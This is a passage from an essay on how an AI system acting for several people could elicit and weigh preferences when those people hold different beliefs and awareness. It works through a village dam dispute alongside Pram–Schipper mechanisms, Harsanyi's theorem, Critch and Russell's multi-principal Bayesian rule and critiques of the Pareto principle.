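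Their main theorem is that no one can do better than by reporting honestly, whatever the others do. This holds at every point in the procedure, as far as each person can foresee the consequences at that point. If everyone is honest, the mediator chooses the option with the highest total value, taking into account everything that anyone was aware of.

Once everyone has the same list, the standard charge makes each person's result equal to the group's total value minus an amount they can't influence, so they want the mediator to find the true maximum. If only one person knows of a possibility, the reward covers any loss from revealing it. If two people know of it, neither can keep it secret by staying silent, so neither needs a reward. In the valley, Dan would have no reason to hide the being if Ben was going to mention it in the first round.

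The theorem requires payments that count equally for everyone and add to the value of the outcome. It also requires private values, which means that once a person knows about a possibility, its value to them doesn't depend on what the others know. The private-values assumption fits a seller who can work out their own costs. It fits Ana less well if the being is a rare animal and Ben has seen its tracks, because her view of the dam should then depend on his evidence as well as her own values.

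Pram and Schipper also assume, correctly, that people can hide possibilities but can't report ones they have never thought of. But a person can make something up. Dan might invent a second being that lives where the channel would go, so that Ana goes back to preferring the dam. In the model, people who hear of a new possibility immediately know its true value to them, so Ana would recognise that the second being should make no difference. Real people might need a long time to work this out. Pram and Schipper acknowledge this limitation and plan to study cases where people have to gather information about what they have just heard. They also describe a version that pays nothing for irrelevant possibilities, but Dan's invention would be relevant if Ana believed it.

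People might also refuse to take part. Ana ends up with −1.5 when Dan speaks and −1 when he stays silent, even though the village makes the better decision when he speaks. Pram and Schipper give a similar example, in which a bidder joins expecting to pay nothing, learns of a new possibility, and ends up paying 3 for an object worth 2 to her. They note that people who suspect that others know more than they do might refuse to join. For purchasing, they propose an auction in which the buyer pays the reward, so that no seller makes a loss. A developer who pays for feedback could similarly pay Dan's reward, which would leave Ana with −0.5. The villagers might still object to any scheme that puts a price on a being they consider sacred.

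### What telling people changes in the valley

The payments matter only when everyone who knows of a possibility would rather keep it secret, as a construction company might after finding a rare animal on its site. People like Ben usually want others to know, and need only a place on the form to write it down. In that case, the developer can use the mechanism's rounds without the payments, by collecting everyone's possibilities, sending back the pooled list and asking for new comparisons.

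The effect on Ana depends on what she thought before. If she had never heard of the being and comes to share all of Ben's views, her totals become −1, 0.5 and 0. A reward model fitted to the new comparisons would rank the channel first and the dam last, as both villagers do. It could also learn from either villager that the rite makes the dam acceptable. If Ana gives the being a probability of only 0.3, she still prefers the dam, but she and Ben now have an ordinary difference of belief, which a survey of the river might reduce.

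Ana's totals stay at 2, 1 and 0 if she had already heard of the being and ruled it out, or if she believes in it but doesn't mind harming it. In both cases her new comparisons would match her old ones, so the fitted reward model would not change. The developer can't infer from an unchanged answer that Ana was a denier, since she may have heard of the being for the first time and dismissed it at once. The developer could find out by asking her, before describing the being, whether she has heard any stories about the river.

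Public argument usually makes people aware of each other's claims, so telling them again would have added little in a dispute like the one over the taniwha at Ngāwhā. It probably helps more to tell annotators who work alone, live far from the river and never meet anyone like Ben.

The developer also can't assume that people will use what they are told. *Matching, Unanticipated Experiences, Divorce, Flirting, Rematching, Etc* (Schipper and Zhang, 2025) cites a survey of applicants for marriage licences, whose median estimate was 50% for the share of American couples who divorce and 0% for their own chance of divorcing. Ana might similarly understand what she reads about the being but leave it out when she compares the dam with the channel.

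### Informing people without persuading them

A critic could say that the method gives Ana new preferences instead of uncovering the ones she had. Schipper and Zhang study a marriage market in which people's preferences change as they become aware of new things, through experience or because someone tells them. A person who wants a new partner can deliberately mention something that changes the potential partner's preferences, which Schipper and Zhang call flirting. They show that people who leave a marriage after such a change can end up better off, worse off or just as well off, judged by their new preferences. So we shouldn't assume that a choice based on greater awareness will turn out better for the person who makes it.

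Karni and Vierø rule out part of this by assuming invariant risk preferences, which keep the values of old outcomes fixed. Schipper reports that he and Wenjun Ma tested this assumption in a 2017 experiment and could not reject it. However, the participants only became aware of extra outcomes in some lotteries, a much smaller change than learning that one's river may be inhabited.

If the assumption is wrong, the developer can misread the result. Suppose that after hearing about the being, Ana gives it a probability of 0.2 and accepts that harming it would be a loss of 3. She also comes to dislike the idea of a dammed river, so the dam's water is now worth only 1.2 to her instead of 2. Her totals are 0.6 for the dam and 0.9 for the channel. A developer who assumed that the water was still worth 2 would infer from the gap of 0.3 that she gives the being a probability of 0.52, more than twice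 the true figure. To avoid this mistake, the developer would have to ask her about the water and the being separately.

A change in Ana's values isn't necessarily a fault in the method, because she may think her new view of the river is better informed and prefer the developer to use it. But her new comparisons may also partly measure how moving Ben's description was, or how much she wanted to please whoever gave it to her.

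Pram and Schipper distinguish between raising a possibility and giving information about it. If a builder says that workers digging near a railway station may or may not find an unexploded Second World War bomb, the statement carries no information because it is always true, but it can still make a buyer think of a cost she had overlooked. The builder gives information by adding that workers will probably find one and lose three days. A neutral description of the being would therefore be that there may or may not be a being in the river and that a dam may or may not harm it. The description would need enough detail for Ben to recognise the being he means, and it should cover the possibilities that only Ana had thought of just as fully.

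Even that description could influence Ana's beliefs. People don't mention possibilities at random, so she may infer that somebody takes the being seriously. The developer could tell her how many villagers believe in it and why, but that would give her evidence that it exists. Leaving this out would keep the description neutral but withhold something a careful person would want to know before voting.

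The developer could therefore ask Ana for her comparisons three times, first before any description, then after describing the bare possibility, and finally after giving the arguments on both sides. The first set has to come before any description because Ana can't go back to being unaware of the being. To measure the effect of the wording, the developer could randomly assign people to read a description by Ben or one by a denier, then compare the two groups' answers. If the answers were similar, the choice of author probably made little difference, though both descriptions could still have influenced people in the same direction.

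## Choosing one policy for parties who keep different world models

After hearing each other out, Ana may still think there is no being in the river, and Ben may still be certain that there is. The village still has to decide what to build, so a system that acts for both of them needs a way to choose that doesn't depend on one of them giving in.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up people's utilities. He assumed that each person ranks options by expected utility, that the group does the same, and that everyone uses the same probabilities. He also assumed the Pareto principle, under which the group must prefer one option to another if all its members do. These assumptions imply that the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

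A similar result holds for a system that acts on behalf of several principals. A policy is a rule for what to do after each possible series of observations. It is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal, in that principal's own judgment, without being worse for another. If two principals share their beliefs, the Pareto-optimal policies are those that maximise the expected value of w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are the principals' utilities and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights.

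A system that added up Ana's and Ben's utilities would still need a probability that the being exists, and each villager would reject the other's figure. More generally, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) explain that when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, no method can combine their preferences into a single group preference of the usual kind that respects everything they agree on.

### A separate decision problem for each principal

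Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, let each principal keep a separate model. They describe each principal's view of the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of a decision-maker who acts step by step and sees only part of what is going on. It has seven components:

| Component | Must the principals share it? |
|---|---|
| Possible states of the world | No |
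| Probabilities of moving between states after each action | No |
| Probabilities of each observation in each state | No |
| Utility of each sequence of states | No |
| Actions the system can take | Yes |
| Observations the system can make | Yes |
| Number of time steps | Yes |

Ana's states can therefore describe only the water, while Ben's also describe the being. The developer doesn't need to pool the two ontologies or translate Ben's utilities into Ana's terms. Critch and Russell were interested in principals with different beliefs, and the principals in their example recognise the same states. Applying the theory to the valley extends it, but their definitions already allow this.

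The developer still has to describe actions and observations in terms that both villagers accept. A camera can record ripples in a pool, but "the being surfaced" is Ben's explanation of the ripples and belongs in his state space. Similarly, the system can arrange for people to sing on the bank before building starts, and only Ben's model needs to include an effect of the singing on the being.

### Deriving the rule

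Let E₁(π) be the first principal's expected utility from policy π according to that principal's own model, and let E₂(π) be the same for the second. Critch and Russell allow the system to choose at random between policies at the start. If we plot the pair (E₁, E₂) for every possible policy, the points therefore fill a convex polygon. The Pareto-optimal policies lie along its upper right edge, and each of them maximises

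w₁E₁(π) + w₂E₂(π)

for some weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Conversely, any policy that maximises such a sum is Pareto-optimal, as long as the system breaks ties in favour of a principal whose weight is zero.

We can treat the weights as probabilities in a coin toss whose result the system never sees. The coin lands on 1 with probability w₁ and on 2 with probability w₂. If it lands on 1, the world follows the first principal's model and the system earns U₁. If it lands on 2, the world follows the second principal's model and the system earns U₂. The system's expected payoff is w₁E₁(π) + w₂E₂(π), the same sum as before. This gives the mixture lemma, which states that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if it is the best policy for this coin-toss problem with some choice of weights.

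Each state in the coin-toss problem is labelled with the model it comes from, such as "Ana's model, dam" or "Ben's model, dam, being harmed", so nobody has to decide which of Ben's states matches which of Ana's. The labels are also why the impossibility result of Danan and colleagues does not apply to the policy. That result concerns groups with one set of probabilities and one separate utility function, whereas here the utility function changes with the model.

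Because the coin-toss problem has a single decision-maker, the system can update on what it sees by Bayes' rule. Suppose it has taken actions a and made observations o, and let Pⱼ(o | a) be the probability that principal j's model gave to those observations after those actions. The probability that the coin landed on j is then proportional to wⱼPⱼ(o | a), so the system should choose the next action x that maximises

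w₁P₁(o | a) · E₁[U₁ | o, a, x] + w₂P₂(o | a) · E₂[U₂ | o, a, x].

The expected utilities are calculated on the assumption that the system keeps following the policy. Each principal's weight is multiplied by how well that principal's model predicted the observations. If the principals have the same beliefs, the two factors are equal and cancel, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

### Dividing a cake

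Critch and Russell illustrate the rule with Alice and Bob, who have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy.

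With equal starting weights, the rule leads to the same policy. If the cake is red, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, cutting it scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 3.

A robot with fixed weights can't match this. If Alice's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot cuts every cake in half. Outside that range, it gives the whole cake to the same person regardless of colour. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two choices tie. The robot could use the colour to break the tie, but Critch and Russell show that one person would still expect no more than 20.

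The agreement is in effect a bet. Each person expects to gain from it, but one ends up with a utility of 30 and the other with 0. Their combined utility is 30 whatever the cake's colour, compared with 40 if the robot had cut it in half.

### The frozen lake experiment

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule in a small simulated grid called FrozenLake. One principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would work as intended. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice made each move fail with probability 0.2, sending the agent to a neighbouring square instead.

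When every move worked, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each success multiplied the ratio of the second principal's weight to the first's by 0.8, so after eight successes the ratio was about 17% of its starting value. At the ninth frame, the agent turned towards goal 1. The researchers then ran the same policy on slippery ice, where the first move happened to fail. The first principal's model had ruled this out, so that principal's weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

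A principal who expects to lose may want to end the cooperation, so Desai and colleagues also used 100 simulations from each position to estimate how the losing principal would have judged the agent's prospects along the way. On ice without slips, the second principal would have expected a good result until the agent turned, and a much worse one after that. On slippery ice, the first principal would have stopped expecting a good result after one move.

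The experiment confirms that the rule behaves as the mathematics predicts, but it used only one small grid, where both principals recognised the same squares and the agent could always see where it was. In the paper's published NeurIPS reviews (2018), one reviewer asked for tests in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings, and another pointed out that the researchers supply the models rather than having the agent learn them. A system for the valley would first have to infer Ana's and Ben's models, which is itself a hard problem.

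### A trial season in the valley

With equal weights and no new observations, the system would choose the channel, which scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, while the dam scores 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. It would choose the dam only if Ana's weight were above 0.6. Whatever the weights, it would choose the channel over doing nothing, because both villagers do.

Suppose the village first spends a season digging test trenches. Ben thinks the being often floods the banks in response to digging, and his model gives a flood a probability of 0.5. Ana's model gives it 0.1. A flood would do no damage, and the season doesn't change either villager's totals for the three options.

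| Result | Ana's weight | Ben's weight | Dam | Channel | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flood | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.82 | Dam |
| Flood | 0.17 | 0.83 | −0.50 | 0.58 | Channel |

In the cake example, both people preferred the bet to an equal split, but here Ben would prefer the channel without any trial. Before the season, Ana expects 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 from this policy, while Ben expects 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25, which is worse for him than either the channel or doing nothing. The policy is still Pareto-optimal, because no other policy would improve his expected result without reducing hers.

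Pareto optimality is therefore only a minimum requirement. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, notes that serving one player and ignoring the other also meets it. Each party has a fallback, which is what it expects without an agreement, and has no reason to accept less. If the fallback is doing nothing, Ben would refuse the flood policy. He might accept a lottery in which the system follows the flood policy with probability 1/3 and otherwise builds the channel. Ana would expect 1.3 from the lottery and Ben 0.25, so both would gain compared with doing nothing. The lottery is also Pareto-optimal, but it maximises the weighted sum only if Ana's starting weight is exactly 5/11. At that weight the flood policy and the channel tie, so the weights alone don't determine the odds of the lottery. Critch lists this as an open problem for the theory.

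The weights can also change a lot if the system runs for years. Each season of digging without a flood multiplies Ana's weight relative to Ben's by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. After five such seasons, Ben's weight would be 5%.

A poor record of predicting floods is some evidence against Ben's model, and so perhaps a reason to worry less about the being, but the rule reduces the weight on everything Ben wants. If he and Ana also disagreed about whose fields to water first, the dry seasons would also lower the priority of his fields. The being might exist but not cause floods, and then a mistake about floods would leave it with less protection. Critch finds it somewhat counterintuitive that better predictions should give a person more influence over values. He points out that the imaginary coin links claims about how the world works to claims about what the system should pursue, even if neither party thinks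 the two are connected.

If the two models assign the same probability to every observation, the weights never change. For example, if the being in Ben's model is a spirit that leaves no trace, the system can watch the river for a century and each villager will have the same influence as on the first day. That influence then depends entirely on the starting weights, which the theory doesn't determine.

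If an observation occurs that both models had ruled out, both weights become zero, and any action satisfies Critch and Russell's condition. The rule would therefore give the principals no guidance when they discovered a possibility they had both overlooked. The developer would have to stop the system and ask them to revise their models.

### Common scales and honest reports

Multiplying all of a person's utilities by 10 doesn't change their choices, but it has the same effect on the weighted sum as multiplying their weight by 10. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until someone chooses a common scale. The valley example assumes that water from the dam is worth 2 to each villager. Both recognise the water, so it makes a convenient unit, but the assumption could be wrong if Ana has a well and Ben doesn't.

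Another approach is to rescale each person's utilities so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) mentions a 2021 result by Brandl that supports adding utilities on this scale. In the valley, Ana's values for the dam, the channel and doing nothing would become 1, 0.5 and 0, and Ben's would become 0, 1 and 0.67. With equal weights, the channel still beats the dam by 0.75 to 0.5. But after a season without a flood, the channel would win on this scale by 0.68 to 0.64, so the choice of scale can decide what the village builds.

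The villagers might also have reasons to misreport their models. One of the NeurIPS reviewers thought the rule would discourage cheating, since a principal whose model predicts badly loses influence, but that isn't always enough. Ben believes the chance of a flood is 0.5. If he reports 0.3 instead, a season without a flood raises Ana's weight only to 0.56, and the system builds the channel whether or not there is a flood. Judged by his true belief, lying raises his result from −0.25 to 0.5. Critch also expects that players may have incentives to misstate their beliefs, and suggests looking for a solution in economists' work on honest reporting.

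### What the parties need to know about each other

Critch and Russell assume that the principals have common knowledge of the policy and of each other's beliefs, meaning that each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on. They also assume that neither principal wants to change their mind after learning the other's view.

This assumption excludes unawareness. If Ana has never conceived of the being, she can't know what Ben believes about it. She could still use her own model to evaluate the flood policy, which mentions only floods, dams and channels, and she would expect 1.9 from it. But her approval would be weak evidence that the policy is good for her, because she might withdraw it once she heard about the being. The method therefore suits villagers who have considered and rejected each other's claims, and the developer should tell everyone about the pooled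 possibilities before using it.

Even people who have talked at length may not meet the assumption. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Critch said that when a disagreement seems persistent, talking further tends to uncover a misunderstanding or a difference in information. Two people who disagree about whether a loss of privacy would distress users, for example, may mean different things by "distress". If one party has evidence the other lacks, Critch suggested in his 2017 paper that the other might trade some influence over the system for that evidence. Ana might accept a lower starting weight to learn what Ben's family has recorded about the river.

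A party who is unaware of something can also lose a bet without realising there was one. Economists call this speculative trade. One example is Heifetz, Meier and Schipper's sale of a firm, in which each side has overlooked what the other has in mind. Suppose Ana and Dan have to divide a cake like Alice and Bob's. Dan proposes that he gets all of it if the river floods this week and Ana gets all of it otherwise. He has seen a landslide blocking a stream above the valley and is 90% sure the blockage will burst and cause a flood. Ana has never thought of landslides and puts the chance of a flood at 10%. Each expects a utility of 27, so the policy passes the rule, but if Ana knew what Dan knows, she would expect only 3.

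Critch told Filan that the theorem shows a conflict between cooperation and fairness, and is not a recommendation. Letting people bet on their own false beliefs makes a joint system more attractive to them at the start, but they may do badly later. He hopes that people will design ways for the parties to share information first. Both sides would then learn about Dan's landslide, but the bet between Ana and Ben over the trenches would remain, because they still disagree after sharing everything they know.

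### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Critch and Russell's case for shifting the weights depends on the principle that a policy is better if every principal prefers it. Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that a group should not always follow its members' unanimous preference. When people agree on a choice but disagree about the reasons for it, their agreement may not deserve respect. *Philippe Mongin*, an account of his work, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

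Alice prefers the cake policy to an equal split only if she thinks the chance of a red cake is above 2/3, and Bob only if he thinks it is below 1/3. No single belief could justify the policy to both of them, so at least one of them is agreeing because of a poor estimate.

Economists have proposed several narrower versions of the Pareto principle. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) requires the group to follow a unanimous preference only when the choice depends on events to which everyone gives the same probability. If Ana and Ben agree about how often clay and steel pipes leak, and both prefer steel, the village must choose steel. It need not accept a bet on floods that they both favor, because they disagree about how likely floods are. Under this condition, the group's probabilities must be a weighted average of its members' probabilities,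 and its utilities a weighted sum of theirs.

Their theorem uses a single state space for everyone, so it again requires a pooled ontology. The developer also needs to know how bad Ana thinks it would be to harm a being she doesn't believe in. With equal weights, the group's probability that the being exists is 0.5. If Ana puts the harm at 3, as Ben does, the dam is worth 2 − 0.5 × 3 = 0.5 to the group and the channel is worth more, at 0.75. If she puts it at 0, the group's figure for the harm is 1.5, and the dam is worth more, at 1.25 compared with 0.88 for the channel. The developer can't infer which figure to use from Ana's choices, because she doesn't believe the being exists. Critch and Russell's rule avoids this problem because it never combines Ana's utilities with Ben's beliefs.

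Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a different test. Everyone must prefer the option, and there must be at least one belief that would justify everyone's preference if they all shared it. They accept trade based on different tastes because tastes can't be wrong, but they think trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that someone is mistaken. The cake policy fails this test. The village's preference for the channel over doing nothing passes, since the channel is worth at least 0.5 to each villager whatever probability they both assign to the being's existence. *Utilitarian Aggregation with Heterogeneous Beliefs* similarly counts only agreements based on beliefs that society can consider reasonable. In the valley, someone would have to decide whether belief in the being is reasonable.

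Agreement on the probabilities can be misleading too. *Bayesian social aggregation* objects that the 2004 condition can force a group to follow a preference that everyone would abandon after pooling their private information. Suppose Ana and Ben agree that a rare animal lives in one of three pools, each equally likely at first. Ana searches the upper pool, Ben searches the lower one, and neither finds it. Each now thinks there is an even chance that the animal is in the middle pool. If draining that pool gives water worth 2 and harming the animal is worth −3, both expect 0.5 from draining it. Since they agree on the probability, the condition requires the village to go ahead. If they shared their findings, they would know that the animal is in the middle pool and that draining it is worth −1.

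The narrower principles protect people from agreeing to bad bets, but they also remove some of the benefit that might have persuaded them to share a system. Critch and Russell were thinking of nations that might otherwise race to build separate AI systems. If the alternative to a risky bet is a war that both sides expect to win, the bet may be the better of two spurious agreements. Ana and Ben have less at stake. One of the NeurIPS reviewers suspected that people would often choose a fairer policy over a Pareto-optimal one.

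### Withholding judgement

A group can also keep a range of probabilities that the being exists, instead of settling on one, and prefer one option to another only if it is better at every probability in the range. If Ana and Ben agree that harm to the being would be a loss of 3, and the range runs from Ana's 0 to Ben's 1, the comparisons are as follows.

| Comparison | Difference in value at probability p | Judgement |
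|---|---|---|
| Channel against nothing | 1 − 0.5p | The channel is better |
| Dam against nothing | 2 − 3p | None |
| Dam against channel | 1 − 2.5p | None |

The group can rule out doing nothing without deciding whether the being exists, but to choose between the dam and the channel, it must judge whether the probability that the being exists is above or below 0.4.

*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) compares principles for groups of this kind. Under the common-taste Pareto principle, which Danan and colleagues introduced in 2016, the group must respect a unanimous preference only if its members have the same tastes over the relevant outcomes. This implies that the group should add up its members' tastes in a utilitarian way and keep only probabilities that are weighted averages of ones its members hold. The 2025 paper proposes a variant that leads to a different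 condition on the group's beliefs.

If Ana didn't mind harm to a being, the villagers would differ in tastes as well as beliefs, and the common-taste principle would give them no guidance. The range is also limited by the members' beliefs, so if neither Ana nor Ben has thought of landslides, averaging their opinions will not add landslides to the possibilities.

A village that withholds judgement still ends up with a dam, a channel or neither. If it builds nothing until it can rank every option, it gets the only result that both villagers consider worse than the channel. If engineers have already started the dam and nobody can show that the channel is better, the dam may go ahead by default. The village could avoid relying on a default by choosing the option whose worst case is best. The worst cases are −1 for the dam, 0.5 for the channel and 0 for nothing, so it would build the channel.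 But this rule gives great power to whoever fears the most harm. If both villagers put the harm at 30, the channel's worst case would be −4, and Ben's certainty would stop the village from building anything, even though Ana is equally certain that nothing would be harmed.

### Finding something that both sides accept

The villagers might not need to rank the dam against the channel if they can find a middle ground, a policy or statement that each can accept without changing their beliefs. The dam with the rite is one. Ana and Ben both value it at 2, more than either values the channel, so it is the better choice under any weights, and a trial season would not change that.

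Only Ben thinks the rite protects anything, but his agreement with Ana isn't spurious, because each would still favour the dam with the rite after coming to share the other's beliefs. A developer could check any proposed compromise in this way, by asking what each party would think of it under the other's world model.

The search could also start with statements. Ana and Ben could both accept "nobody should build the dam without the rite", though Ana would reject "the rite protects the being". Vaguer statements are easier to agree on but may not settle anything. Both villagers might sign a statement that the river should stay healthy, with Ana thinking of clean water and Ben of a calm being, and still disagree about the plain dam. The developer should ask which of the actual options each person thinks a statement permits.

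A middle ground may also be too burdensome or may not exist. If the rite took so many days of work that it lowered the plan's value to each villager by 1.2, the dam with the rite would be worth 0.8 to both Ana and Ben. Ben would still prefer it to the channel, but Ana, who values the channel at 1, would not. And if Ben believed that no rite could protect the being from a dam, the villagers would again have to choose between the dam and the channel, using whatever weights they could agree on.
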